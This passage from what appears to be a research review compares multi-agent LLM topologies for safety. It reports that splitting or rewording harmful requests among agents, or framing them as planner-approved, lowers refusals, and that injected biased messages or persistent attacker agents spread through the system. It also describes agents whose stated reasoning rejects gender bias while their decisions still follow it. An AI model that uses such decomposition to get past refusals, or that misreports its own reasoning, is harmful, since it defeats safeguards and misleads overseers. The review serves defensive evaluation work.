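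Twenty tasks can reveal only large differences. Even if no attack succeeds in 20 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 17%. Yang and Shi point out that Kim and colleagues' results from 20 tasks had margins of error of about 20 percentage points. The evaluator should therefore keep the deployed topology and the one in which the supplier validated the filter, whatever the screening finds. Every topology still needs clean runs with the safeguard on, because screening for successful attacks doesn't reveal false alarms.

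### Predicting the risky topology from its graph

An evaluator could save far more if the graph alone showed which topology was risky. Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, test this idea with the successor representation, a method from reinforcement learning. They write the topology as a matrix P, in which the weights of each agent's links normally add up to 1, and calculate:

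M = (I − γP)⁻¹ = I + γP + γ²P² + …

I is the identity matrix, P² represents influence that travels through two links, and γ, which they set to 0.9, gives longer routes less weight. M therefore adds up all the routes by which one agent can influence another. Parks and Alharthi take three measures from it:

- The spectral radius is the size of the largest eigenvalue, a factor by which the matrix stretches certain inputs. They use it to predict how errors build up.
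- The spectral gap is the difference in size between the two largest eigenvalues. They use it to predict how quickly agents agree.
- The condition number is the most the matrix can stretch any input divided by the least. They use it to predict how far a disturbance to the input shifts the final result.

The predictions were tested on a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had to update a number, a letter and a level by applying fixed rules over 12 steps, with 100 trials in each topology. A rank correlation of 1 means a measure put the three topologies in the right order, and −1 means it reversed the order.

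| Measure or result | Chain | Mesh | Star | Reported rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral radius | 1.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | |
| Accumulated error | 2,094 | 1,241 | 1,184 | −1.0 |
| Spectral gap | 0.00 | 9.23 | 9.00 | |
| Growth in disagreement | 0.27 | −1.66 | −3.44 | +0.5 |
| Condition number | 9.95 | 13.00 | 28.61 | |
| Shift after a disturbance | 238 | 247 | 444 | +1.0 |

The condition number predicted the observed order of the three topologies, but a useless measure would do so one time in six, because three topologies can be ordered in only six ways. Parks and Alharthi acknowledge that three ranks give almost no statistical power. The results for the chain and the mesh differ by about 10, with a standard error of about 28, so they are too close to separate. The experiment shows little beyond the star being more sensitive than the other two.

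The chain should have been the most stable topology according to its spectral radius, but it accumulated the most error. The reported correlation of −1.0 should be about −0.87, because the mesh and the star have the same spectral radius.

Parks and Alharthi attribute the failure to averaging. Each step in the chain depends on one agent's answer, whereas the other topologies combine several answers, so their random mistakes partly cancel out. The corrected measure they propose still ranks the chain as the most stable, although they state that it gives the right order. Their formula leaves the chain at 1, and the roughly 50% reduction they describe for the mesh and star lowers those only to about 5.

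Averaging is a plausible explanation, but its effect could depend on the number of calls as much as on the wiring. The chain has 12 agents and makes 12 calls. The star has four outer agents and a judge, all of which act at every step, for a total of 60 calls. The mesh has four agents that each answer twice at every step, for a total of 96. Independent attempts with no communication might also have reduced the error.

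The number of agents affects the condition number too. It is about 5.4 for a chain of five, compared with 9.95 for the chain of 12. With five agents, it is about 12.3 for the fully connected system and 28.6 for the star, so the chain still ranks as the most robust by this measure. Chataigner and colleagues found chains less robust than fully connected systems when they injected biased messages. Their task and schedules were different, but an evaluator who had relied on the condition number would have skipped one of the most vulnerable topologies.

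A single number for each graph can't show that a star is vulnerable at its hub and resistant at its outer nodes. The formula from Abedini and colleagues captures this difference, but it requires estimates of how easily the agents change their minds and whom they trust, and those estimates come from running the system.

Predictions based on measured behaviour have also had mixed results, in two studies that looked at performance rather than safety. Kim and colleagues built a model that picked the best-performing architecture in 87% of held-out configurations. They also proposed a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. Yang and Shi tested this rule in customer service, and in the two settings where it predicted a benefit, the team of agents did worse by 13 and 22 points. A design flaw may have contributed, since the agent that planned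 the work could not see the tools' specifications.

These measures can help an evaluator decide which topologies and fault positions to screen first, but none has enough evidence behind it to justify leaving out a topology or fault position.

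## Testing whether models still refuse harmful tasks that are split among agents

Refusal is a convenient safeguard to test across topologies because it needs no extra component. The evaluator gives the same harmful requests to the same model, first alone and then in each topology, and records whether any agent declines. Hagag and colleagues did this in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (April 2026).

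### Three benchmarks and four outcomes

The tests use adapted versions of three benchmarks that other researchers built for single agents. BrowserART has 100 harmful tasks in a web browser, such as fraud and defamation. RedCode-Gen has 160 requests for malicious code. The 44 tasks from OS-Harm take place on a desktop computer and include harassment and forgery. The tests also include 42 to 50 harmless tasks for each benchmark, to check that the systems can still do ordinary work.

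The 13 configurations were a single agent, six stars with different divisions of roles, a chain, a mesh, and four versions with more memory, two of the star and two of the mesh. GPT-4o ran in every configuration on all three benchmarks. Five other models ran on the browser tasks. Two of them also ran on the desktop tasks, and one on the code tasks. None of the agents' prompts mentioned safety, so any refusal came from the model's own training.

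Each run had one of four outcomes: a refusal during planning, a refusal during execution, some harmful action without a completed task, or a completed harmful task. Language models judged the outcomes, and the researchers corrected the errors they found. When the researchers finally checked a tenth of the remaining logs, they still found discrepancies in 7% of those they checked, so differences of a few percentage points between topologies mean little.

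### The ranking reverses between browser and code tasks

The chain, mesh and star each have four specialists, and the star also has a coordinator. The table gives GPT-4o's results. "Refused" is the total number of refusals across both stages.

| System | Browser: completed harm | Browser: refused | Code: completed harm | Code: refused | Desktop: completed harm | Desktop: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
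| Single agent | 10.0% | 76.0% | 9.4% | 86.9% | 4.5% | 77.3% |
| Star | 31.0% | 47.0% | 17.5% | 57.5% | 9.1% | 84.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 59.0% | 42.5% | 34.4% | 15.9% | 77.3% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 82.0% | 20.6% | 60.0% | 13.6% | 79.5% |

On browser tasks, the star was the riskiest system and the mesh was safer than a single agent. On code tasks, the chain was by far the riskiest and the star completed the fewest harmful tasks of the three. If a developer had replaced a star with a chain in a code-writing system because of the browser results, the system would have completed harmful tasks at more than twice the rate.

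The ranking of the star and the mesh on code tasks is less certain. The mesh completed slightly more harmful tasks, but the star took at least one harmful action in more tasks (42.5%, compared with 40.0% for the mesh).

The ranking is the same on the desktop tasks as on the code tasks, but for a different reason. The single agent and the chain both refused 34 of the 44 desktop tasks, but the chain was better at completing the rest. It completed seven harmful tasks, while the single agent completed two. Measuring only completed harm would wrongly suggest that the chain had weakened the model's refusals.

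Performance on harmless tasks did not reveal the difference in safety. In the browser, the star completed 97.6% of harmless tasks and the single agent 92.9%, but the star completed three times as many harmful tasks.

### How splitting a request could prevent a refusal

Hagag and colleagues attribute these differences largely to task visibility. One example is the employer who asks the hiring system for a pretext to reject every applicant over fifty.

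In a star, the hiring agent acts as coordinator, reading the whole request and dividing it into assignments. It might ask the intake agent for the dates in each application and the skills agent for the weaknesses in a few of them. Both assignments look like ordinary work, so neither specialist has an obvious reason to refuse. In the experiment, the software started each specialist with no history except the coordinator's instruction, so the specialist had only that instruction to judge by.

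In a chain, the intake agent might turn the request into a list of screening criteria. The skills agent receives the criteria without the reason for them, and each later agent works from text further removed from the original request. In GPT-4o's code chain, which ran from design to coding to review to testing, agents refused only 8.1% of harmful requests during planning. The researchers suggest that a malicious request looked like a normal specification once it entered this familiar workflow. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) offers indirect support. It tracks whether a marked piece of information survives as agents pass it along, and fully connected systems delivered it almost perfectly because it did not have to pass through several agents.

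When every agent in a mesh sees the request, any of them can recognise its purpose and decline. On browser tasks, 78% of requests to the mesh led to a refusal during planning, compared with 45% for the star.

The reversal could also arise partly because code instructions reveal more about a task's purpose than browser instructions do. An instruction to click a button reveals almost nothing about its purpose, whereas an instruction to write a program has to describe what the program does. Specialists in the code star could often tell that something was wrong even without the original request, and they refused 51 of the 119 tasks that got past the coordinator, compared with only 2 of 55 in the browser star.

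### Evidence that visibility is only part of the explanation

On browser tasks, the star's coordinator refused during planning 45% of the time, compared with 75% for the single agent. Both received the whole request, so hidden information can't explain the drop. The prompt asked the coordinator to decide which specialist to dispatch next, which may have distracted it from deciding whether to do the task at all.

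Delegation doesn't always have this effect. The three stars with only a coordinator and one executor completed 3% to 5% of the harmful browser tasks, fewer than the single agent. Their coordinators refused 82% to 94% of requests during planning. On code tasks, however, the same three designs completed 14% to 25%, compared with 9.4% for the single agent.

Completed harm was highest with two specialists. It should have risen with more specialists if dividing a task more finely hid its purpose better. With two, three and four specialists, completed harm was 38%, 27% and 31% on browser tasks, and 25.6%, 23.8% and 17.5% on code tasks. In the code tests, where harm fell steadily, several specialists kept the same programming tool.

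The memory tests should have helped answer this question, because shared memory lets every agent see the others' actions and reasoning. The table shows the proportion of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed.

| System and benchmark | Private memory | Plus own earlier reasoning | Full shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, browser | 31.0% | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Star, code | 17.5% | 21.2% | 23.8% |
| Star, desktop | 9.1% | 13.6% | 9.1% |
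| Mesh, browser | 7.0% | 11.0% | 8.0% |
| Mesh, code | 20.6% | 19.4% | 15.0% |
| Mesh, desktop | 13.6% | 15.9% | 18.2% |

More memory helped consistently in only one of the six cases, the mesh on code tasks. This is evidence against visibility being the whole explanation, but the test is imperfect because a record of actions and reasoning may not include the original request.

The comparison of topologies can't isolate the effect of visibility either, because the wiring changed too. The specialists in the star couldn't see the full request, whereas every agent in the mesh could see it and there was no coordinator. A cleaner experiment would show the full request to the star's specialists or hide it from some agents in the mesh.

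Incompetence seems unlikely to be the main reason for the mesh's good browser result. The mesh completed only 81% of harmless tasks, but with shared memory it completed 97.6% of them and still only 8% of the harmful ones.

### Models that refuse more reliably

The differences between topologies were much smaller for some other models. The table shows completed harm on the browser tasks.

| Model | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
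|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 37% | 21% | 20% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 35% | 26% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

When the agents were connected in a star, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 at most 7%, however the roles were divided. The highest rates for Qwen3-VL and Llama 70B were 40% and 42%. GPT-5.4 completed none of the 160 code tasks when run as a single agent, a star or a mesh, and two when run as a chain. Hagag and colleagues infer that models with stronger safety training can detect harmful intent from partial information.

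Counting only completed harmful tasks understates how much GPT-5.4's behavior worsened. In one star with a single executor, its refusals during planning fell from 93% to 61%. It completed only 3% of the harmful tasks, but it took some harmful action without finishing in another 25%, compared with 3% when it worked alone. A system that stops halfway through a harmful browser task may already have sent a message or changed an account.

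The desktop results were also less reassuring. GPT-5.4 completed 11.4% of the harmful tasks alone and 15.9% in two of the simple stars, a difference of two tasks. GPT-5-mini completed two tasks alone and seven in a chain. With only 44 tasks, the margins of error are wide.

The developers of these models have all since released newer ones, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how a system built today would behave. The experiments also left out monitors and separate guardrails, which might have stopped some of the harm. Hagag and colleagues built ORBIT so that researchers could vary such defences together with the topology.

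### Later tests of delegation

Later studies mostly compare a single agent with a team, so they show more about delegation than about how star, chain and mesh layouts rank. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 49 hazardous tasks. Each model worked alone and then as a pair, in which a coordinator could delegate to a subordinate that saw only the instruction it was given.

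| Model | Complied fully when alone | Coordinator passed on the harmful intent | Subordinate fully carried out its instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 6.1% | 4.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5% | 16.3% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% | 2.0% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5 | 22.4% | 2.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 30.6% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 65.3% | 77.6% |

With delegation, four models fully executed more tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 fully executed fewer. The changes for Gemini and Kimi were two tasks each. A reasonable model might accept some of the requests, such as one for an employee monitoring system, which may help explain why every model complied with some requests when alone.

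The last column may overstate the harm because, by Ying and colleagues' definition, it also counts subordinates that fully carry out harmless instructions. GPT-5's coordinator passed on harmful intent in one task, but its subordinate fully carried out the coordinator's instruction in 18. Ying and colleagues conclude that the coordinator had not removed enough of the harmful content, but some of those 18 instructions may have been harmless. Some of the harm was probably real, because GPT-5 made malicious tool calls in 34.7% of tasks when its subordinate had tools.

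The coordinator's prompt also included a deadline or other pressure to finish, and the single agent's did not. Removing the pressure cut DeepSeek's full-execution rate from 77.6% to 46.9%, still above the 30.6% it reached as a single agent. The pressure accounted for about two thirds of the apparent effect of delegation on DeepSeek. For GPT-5, removing it made little difference.

Claude's results show why it matters which agent refuses. Without tools, its coordinator refused 71.4% of the tasks. With tools, the coordinator refused only 32.7%, but the subordinate refused 65.3% and made no malicious tool calls. If a developer kept the Claude coordinator but replaced the subordinate with a cheaper model, the system could lose much of this protection.

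### Rewording a request without adding an agent

A coordinator rewords a request as well as dividing it. In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested these effects separately. They wrote two versions of each of 30 harmful requests, one openly harmful and one phrased as routine work. They sent each version to a model both directly and through a planner that wrote steps for the model to carry out.

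Rewording the requests alone increased compliance, without a second agent. Over a larger set of 114 requests, it raised compliance by 16 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 24 for DeepSeek-Chat, but by almost nothing for Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) similarly found in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that leading agents refused harmful tasks far more often when given them whole than when given them in pieces.

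The planner sometimes cancelled this increase. GPT-4o-mini complied with 43.3% of the open requests when it received them directly. Rewording them raised compliance to 64.4%, but sending the reworded requests through a Claude planner brought it back down to 43.3%. An evaluator who compared only the first and last conditions would miss both effects.

The planner did so mainly by refusing. In a related test with the open requests, GPT-4o-mini complied in 6.3% of cases where the planner refused and 78.6% of cases where it wrote steps. The requests it wrote steps for probably looked less harmful to begin with, so the steps may not have caused all of the difference.

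Compliance also depended on the instructions to the receiving model. Liu, Wang and colleagues normally told it that the planner had validated and approved the task. When they told it to evaluate the task independently instead, compliance fell from 60.0% to 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and to 23.3% for DeepSeek-Chat. These models only wrote text and had no tools. The measured rates also depended on which language model judged the answers. Under one alternative judge, the effect of rewording on GPT-4o-mini disappeared in a smaller sample.

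Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, tested this explanation on agents that operate a computer. The users' instructions were harmless, and the danger came from the environment, such as a fraudulent website. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73.0% of 300 tasks when it worked alone and in 92.7% when it worked under a GPT-5 coordinator. The coordinated agents could take up to 25 steps and the single agent up to 15, which may account for some of the gap.

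Their follow-up experiment is more informative. It used 43 tasks that Claude had consistently refused alone but never refused as part of the team. When one copy of Claude received the coordinator's entire list of subtasks, the attack success rate was 79.1%, compared with 27.9% when Claude received the original instruction. Dividing the work among agents can't have caused this rise, because a single agent saw every subtask. Rewriting the instruction as subtasks had removed whatever prompted the refusals. This may also be why shared memory helped so little in the earlier experiments, since a full list of small steps can still leave out their purpose.

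The 43 tasks are an extreme sample, chosen because the team had failed on them. In another test, on 80 tasks, Ding and colleagues varied how many steps the coordinator could hand over in one assignment. It refused 5 tasks when the limit was two steps and 15 when it could hand over all 20. It saw the user's full instruction every time, so planning in small steps seems to have made the coordinator itself less likely to notice the danger.

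### Responsibility as a rival explanation

Agents may also notice a problem and leave it to another agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this diffusion of responsibility in star-shaped teams of one manager and eight programmers. The tasks set safety against cost and did not call for a refusal. In one, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program's safety score was the share of sepsis cases it caught.

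The gap between the single agent and the team was not reliably smaller for more capable models. For Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team scored 59 points lower than the single agent on the sepsis task but 3 points lower on a news recommendation task. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap on the sepsis task was about 1 point.

One comparison helps to separate the effect of knowing the safety requirements from the effect of being responsible for them. Across the five models, giving every programmer a document with the safety requirements raised the sepsis score by 15 points. Making one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system, raised it by 26, and doing both raised it by 32. Having a safety lead made the agents test the finished program more often, but the document didn't.

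In a statistical analysis, differences in whether agents tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap between the team and the single agent. The model that labelled these behaviours was given each run's final result, which could have biased its labels, although it had to quote evidence for them. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

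### Separating the causes in a new system

An evaluator can combine these methods to find out why a particular system has stopped refusing. In the hiring star, the evaluator would run the same harmful requests in five versions.

| Version | What a change from the previous row suggests |
|---|---|
| One agent receives the original request | |
| One agent receives all of the hiring agent's assignments together | Splitting or rewording removed the signs of harm |
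| Four specialists receive one assignment each | Separating the work among agents matters |
| Each specialist also receives the original request | Task visibility matters |
| Each specialist is also told to judge the request independently | Instructions about responsibility matter |

The single agent should have the same tools as the four specialists combined, and the harmless tasks should run in all five versions.

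The assignments exist only for requests that the hiring agent didn't refuse, so the evaluator should report that agent's refusals separately and compare the five versions on the remaining requests. The evaluator should also rerun the first version on those requests. Ding and colleagues chose tasks that Claude had refused every time, but when they reran the original instructions, over a quarter of the attacks succeeded.

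## Measuring how a false or biased message spreads

A false statement can spread between agents even if none of them receives a harmful request it could refuse. If the references agent wrongly reports that an applicant was dismissed for theft, the hiring agent may believe it. An evaluator needs to know how far such a message would spread without a filter or reviewer before crediting either one with stopping it.

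### Replacing one answer and rerunning the system

Chataigner and colleagues measure how a biased answer spreads by running the system on the same case twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with one agent's answer replaced by a prepared biased one. They never replace an answer in the final round, because that would directly interfere with the outcome.

Writing the biased answer in advance ensures that every topology receives the same message. If researchers instead tell an agent to be biased, the agent writes its own message, which may differ between topologies.

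The comparison covers only agents that the replaced answer could have reached. It uses three main measures:

- **Decision divergence** is the share of an agent's decisions that differ between the two runs. The average across the agents is the total decision divergence.
- **System decision divergence** is the share of final decisions that differ.
- **Bias adoption** is the share of decisions that moved to the biased answer minus the share that moved away from it.

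Suppose an evaluator replaces the references agent's answers on 100 applications with advice to interview every man and reject every woman. The hiring agent then changes 12 decisions, 9 towards that advice and 3 away from it. Its decision divergence is 12% and its bias adoption is 6%. If 6 decisions had moved each way, bias adoption would be zero, even though 12 decisions would still have changed.

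Chataigner and colleagues also measure fairness with the equal-opportunity difference. This is the gap between how often the system answers "yes" for men and for women, counting only people for whom "yes" is the correct answer. If the hiring system recommends 80% of qualified men and 75% of qualified women, the difference is 0.05. If a biased message changes those rates to 90% and 50%, the difference rises by 0.35, to 0.40. The formula subtracts the lower rate from the higher one, so a message that turned a five-point lead for women into a five-point lead for men would leave the difference unchanged.

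### Biased answers in five topologies

Chataigner and colleagues tested their five topologies with five models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The agents predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, would reoffend within two years, or would return to hospital within 30 days. Each task had 1,000 cases, divided equally by gender and correct answer, and each configuration ran five times. The injected answer was always yes for men and no for women, and a crude stereotype was given to justify it.

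The largest changes in fairness came from Qwen3-8B, one of the smaller models. Replacing a single answer raised the equal-opportunity difference by up to 0.70 in the chain and 0.61 in the ring. The largest increase in the fully connected system was 0.25, and that required replacing four of the five agents' first answers.

The majority vote in the fully connected system can't be the whole explanation, because decision divergence measures the agents' answers before the vote. The table shows the total decision divergence for Qwen3-8B.

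| Task | Chain, one answer replaced (worst position) | Fully connected, four first answers replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 15% | 10% |
| Reoffending | 41% | 15% |
| Return to hospital | 44% | 12% |

The agents themselves changed fewer decisions in the fully connected system, although the difference was small on the income task. Voting then kept some of the remaining changes out of the final decisions. In one test of this system, 10% of the agents' decisions changed but only 5% of the final decisions did.

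A likely reason for the agents' resistance is that each agent in the fully connected system and the mesh judges the case before reading another agent's answer. In the chain, every agent after the first sees another agent's answer before forming a view. Results from the ring offer some support for this explanation. The ring's first agent also makes the final decision, with its own earlier answer in view, and it changed fewer decisions than the last agent in the chain, regardless of where the bias entered.

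### The hub and the last steps

In the star, again with Qwen3-8B, replacing the hub's first answer changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions and 22% of the hub's own final decisions. Replacing the answers of one, two or three outer agents changed almost nothing. An evaluator who replaced only outer agents' answers might conclude that the star didn't need a message filter.

In the chain, divergence generally grew as the replaced answer moved closer to the final decision. For Gemma-4-26B-A4B, it rose from 17% when the first agent's answer was biased to 30% when the fourth agent's was. Part of this increase may come from the averaging, because a biased first answer can affect four later agents, some of them far away, while a biased fourth answer can affect only the last.

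In the ring, however, replacing the fifth agent's answer, which goes straight to the agent that makes the final decision, changed about 14% of Qwen3-8B's decisions. Replacing the fourth agent's answer changed 28%. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that the deciding agent can resist a blatant stereotype that arrives directly, but detects it less reliably after the fifth agent has paraphrased it. A filter tested only on the original wording could also miss the paraphrase.

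The agents' explanations were also unreliable. Chataigner and colleagues read about 100 income-task cases where the decision had moved towards the bias. Some agents explicitly rejected reasoning based on gender and still reversed their decision. When assessing women, they dismissed evidence they had accepted in the clean run, such as education and capital gains. A reviewer that looked only for sexist language would miss these cases.

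### Separating bias from ordinary instability

Some decisions change even between clean runs, so only the divergence beyond that level can be attributed to the injected answer. For Qwen3-8B and the two Gemma models, the clean runs hardly differed from one another. But for Qwen3.5-9B, the divergence after an injection in the chain or ring was no greater than the divergence between clean runs, so it isn't evidence that bias spread.

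In a further control, on Qwen3-8B, Chataigner and colleagues replaced answers with ones chosen without regard to gender and justified by education, criminal history or medical history. These answers often changed more decisions than the biased ones did, but bias adoption stayed close to zero. Any unexpected answer could change the system's decisions, but only the biased answers shifted them in a consistent direction.

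The models also reacted differently. Gemma-4-12B changed up to 20% of the chain's final decisions, but the changes did not consistently follow the bias, and the equal-opportunity difference barely changed. In chains and rings, Gemma-4-26B-A4B tended to move away from the injected answer. Auditors who checked only fairness would have missed much of the disruption to Gemma-4-12B. If they had counted only changed decisions, they would have treated all three models as if they had adopted the bias.

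### Errors in a chain and errors in a vote

In a chain of agents, an error's position affects how likely it is to reach the final decision. Suppose each agent in a chain of five passes on an error it receives with probability 0.7. An error by the first agent has to survive four steps to affect the final decision, so the probability is 0.7⁴, or 24%. An error by the fourth agent has to survive only one step, so the probability is 70%.

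Real agents don't follow this rule exactly. On the income task, Qwen3-8B's divergence fell at the first agent after the biased answer and then stayed fairly stable, whereas the calculation predicts that it would keep falling at every step.

Now suppose five agents vote, and each is independently wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong when at least three agents are wrong:

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ = 0.0086, or 0.9%

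This result depends on the agents making mistakes independently. Suppose a false message misleads all five agents in 5% of cases. In the other cases, each agent makes independent mistakes just often enough to keep its overall error rate at 10%. The majority is then wrong in 5.1% of cases, about six times as often as when all mistakes are independent.

The result also depends on how the agents divide the work. If each agent handles a separate part and every part has to be right, the system fails whenever any agent makes a mistake.

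| Five agents, each wrong 10% of the time | System wrong |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, independent errors | 0.9% |
| Majority vote, a shared error in 5% of cases | 5.1% |
| Majority vote, all agents always wrong together | 10% |
| Separate parts, all of which must be right | 41% |

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses the assumption in the last row to derive a limit on error amplification, the system's failure rate divided by a single agent's. With n independent agents and no checking, amplification can't exceed n. In the table it is 0.41/0.1, or 4.1. A hub that catches some errors reduces amplification. Kim and colleagues likewise say centralised systems correct errors because an orchestrator compares the agents' reasoning before combining their work.

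*Biological Motifs* also cites measured amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for a centralised system. These figures support the value of a hub that checks, but the formula can't account for their size, because under its assumptions a factor of 17.2 would require at least 18 agents. The measured factors therefore can't be used to predict how often the five-agent hiring system will fail.

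### The opposite finding in NetSafe

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *NetSafe* that highly connected systems are more vulnerable to false information, which seems to contradict the results for bias. They used six GPT-4o-mini agents, including one attacker that argued for a wrong answer throughout ten turns. The other five answered independently in the first turn, then updated their answers after reading their neighbours'.

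The paper's headline result is a 29.7% fall in task performance in a star topology. On 153 true-or-false questions, the normal agents' average accuracy in the star fell from 95.03% to 66.80%, which is a drop of 28.2 percentage points, or 29.7% of the starting value. The abstract also attributes the result to the star, but the introduction refers more generally to topologies with high connectivity.

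The main text also describes the star's accuracy as "dropping by 26.0%", but that figure is how much higher the chain's final accuracy (84.18%) is than the star's (66.80%). The 2024 version of *NetSafe* was closer, describing the two scores as "differing by 26.0%".

The network that the paper calls a star has an efficiency score of 0.833, based on the shortest distances between agents. A pure star with six agents would score 0.667, so this network isn't a pure star. A hub surrounded by a ring of linked outer agents scores exactly 0.833. The table gives average accuracy on the true-or-false questions, with link counts inferred from the efficiency scores.

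| Topology | One-way links | First turn | Tenth turn, one attacker | Tenth turn, two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 10 | 93.5% | 84.2% | 81.4% |
| Tree | 10 | 93.9% | 75.0% | 63.4% |
| Ring | 12 | 93.9% | 78.2% | 71.7% |
| Star with outer ring | 20 | 95.0% | 66.8% | 57.0% |
| Fully connected | 30 | 94.1% | 80.4% | 58.5% |

Without an attacker, final accuracy was between 91.8% and 93.7% in every topology, so the attack caused most of the decline.

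With one attacker, the fully connected system, which has the most links, did better than every topology except the chain. On a set of mathematics problems it had the highest final accuracy, though all five topologies finished within three points of one another. The number of links therefore can't explain the ranking. But adding a second attacker lowered the fully connected system's score by another 22 points and the chain's by only 3.

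The attacker sat at the hub of the star in these tests. When Yu, Wang and colleagues moved it to an outer position on a set of commonsense questions, final accuracy rose from 53.5% to 55.5%. The attacker's position mattered far less than in the bias experiments, perhaps because the outer ring gave it more routes and because it could repeat its argument every turn.

The choice of model sometimes mattered more than the topology. With Claude 3 Haiku, final accuracy on the true-or-false questions was between 9% and 29% in all five topologies. Guessing would give 50%, so most of the normal agents had adopted the attacker's answers.

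Yu, Wang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could persuade agents to accept stereotypes. GPT-4o-mini rejected almost all of them in every topology, and the researchers describe the systems as nearly impervious to this attack. In an appendix, however, they report that the attack cut Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from about 96% to 69% in a chain, 73% in a tree and 70% when fully connected, so the topology made little difference.

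### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ in almost every part of the test except the names of the topologies.

| | Chataigner and colleagues | *NetSafe* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the false message | One or more replaced answers, then normal behaviour | An attacker that argues in every turn |
| Independent first answers | Only in the mesh and fully connected system | In every topology |
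| Length | Three rounds for peers, one pass along the chain | Ten turns in every topology |
| Links in the chain | One-way | Two-way |
| Final decision | Majority vote or one chosen agent | None |
| Main results | Changed decisions and fairness | Average accuracy of the normal agents |

One reason for the conflict is probably whether the attacker persists. A fully connected system can recover from a single biased answer, because the affected agent returns to normal and the other agents still have their own views. A persistent attacker in the same system reaches every other agent directly and repeatedly.

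This difference grows with more rounds. In *NetSafe*, accuracy after three turns was 89.3% in the chain and 88.4% in the fully connected system. If the experiment had stopped there, as the peer discussions in the bias study did, the two would have looked almost equally robust. The gap between the best and worst topologies was 5 points after three turns and 17 points after ten.

The two studies also use chains differently. In the bias study, an agent in the chain reads a biased answer before forming its own view, and the last agent makes the decision. In *NetSafe*, all the agents first answer independently, and the score averages agents close to the attacker with agents several links away, so a chain can score well even if the attacker's neighbour is badly misled.

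The result of a majority vote can't be predicted from average accuracy either. The five normal agents in the fully connected system were wrong an average of 19.6% of the time after ten turns. If their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong about 5% of the time. If exactly three were wrong whenever any were, the majority would be wrong 33% of the time. If no more than two were ever wrong on the same question, the majority would always be right.

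Accuracy can also miss the harm that the bias study measured. Chataigner and colleagues found that their biased answers left accuracy fairly stable, even where fairness changed a lot. If the system began wrongly rejecting one woman and correctly accepting one man it had previously rejected, its accuracy would stay the same. By *NetSafe*'s measure, the attack might have looked nearly harmless in every topology.

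The two studies therefore don't refute each other, and neither supports a general rule about dense connections. In the hiring system, a hidden instruction that corrupts one summary is like the single replaced answer, while a compromised references agent that keeps arguing for a favoured applicant is like the attacker in *NetSafe*.

An evaluator could test the rival explanations directly by running the chain and the fully connected system with the false message sent either once or in every round. Each version would run with and without independent first answers, which makes eight combinations. Repeating the message in the chain would require passing each application along it several times. By logging every agent's answer after each round, the evaluator could also see the effects of time and of the aggregation rule without additional runs.

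### Spread over several steps

A bias can spread between agents through messages that never state it. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave the first of six agents a hidden bias towards an animal and measured how often each agent named that animal after a conversation. They excluded conversations that mentioned the animal, which made up under 1% of the total. In control conversations, the first agent promoted unrelated content instead.

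For one animal, the lion, the average effect was as follows in a one-way chain.

| Agent | Times as likely to name the animal as after a control conversation |
|---|---|
| Compromised agent | 20.2 |
| One step away | 6.3 |
| Two steps away | 5.0 |
| Three steps away | 3.3 |
| Four steps away | 2.0 |
| Five steps away | 2.1 |

The effect weakened along the chain but was still measurable in the last agent, where it was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals. Letting messages travel back along the chain as well made no significant difference, but both versions were chains. Weckbecker and colleagues expect systems with a central hub to be more vulnerable, but they did not test one.

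The control conversations are important because any conversation could change the agents' answers. The last agent was up to 437 times as likely to name the target animal as an agent that had not taken part in a conversation, but the largest increase over the control was about sevenfold.

The practical harm in their other experiment was small. In a three-agent chain, they compared messages chosen to reduce truthfulness with messages chosen to increase it. Accuracy on a truthfulness test differed by an average of 1.0 percentage point in the compromised agent and 0.4 points in the agent two steps later.

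*Mind Viruses* (2026) similarly found that ideas spread less among coding agents when they had to pass through more intermediaries. Much of the spread came directly from the first affected agent, which could keep communicating with the others. A test with several agents can therefore look like a chain of transmission when one agent is sending the idea directly to most of the others. Recording which agent first sent the idea to each of the others would distinguish these two cases.

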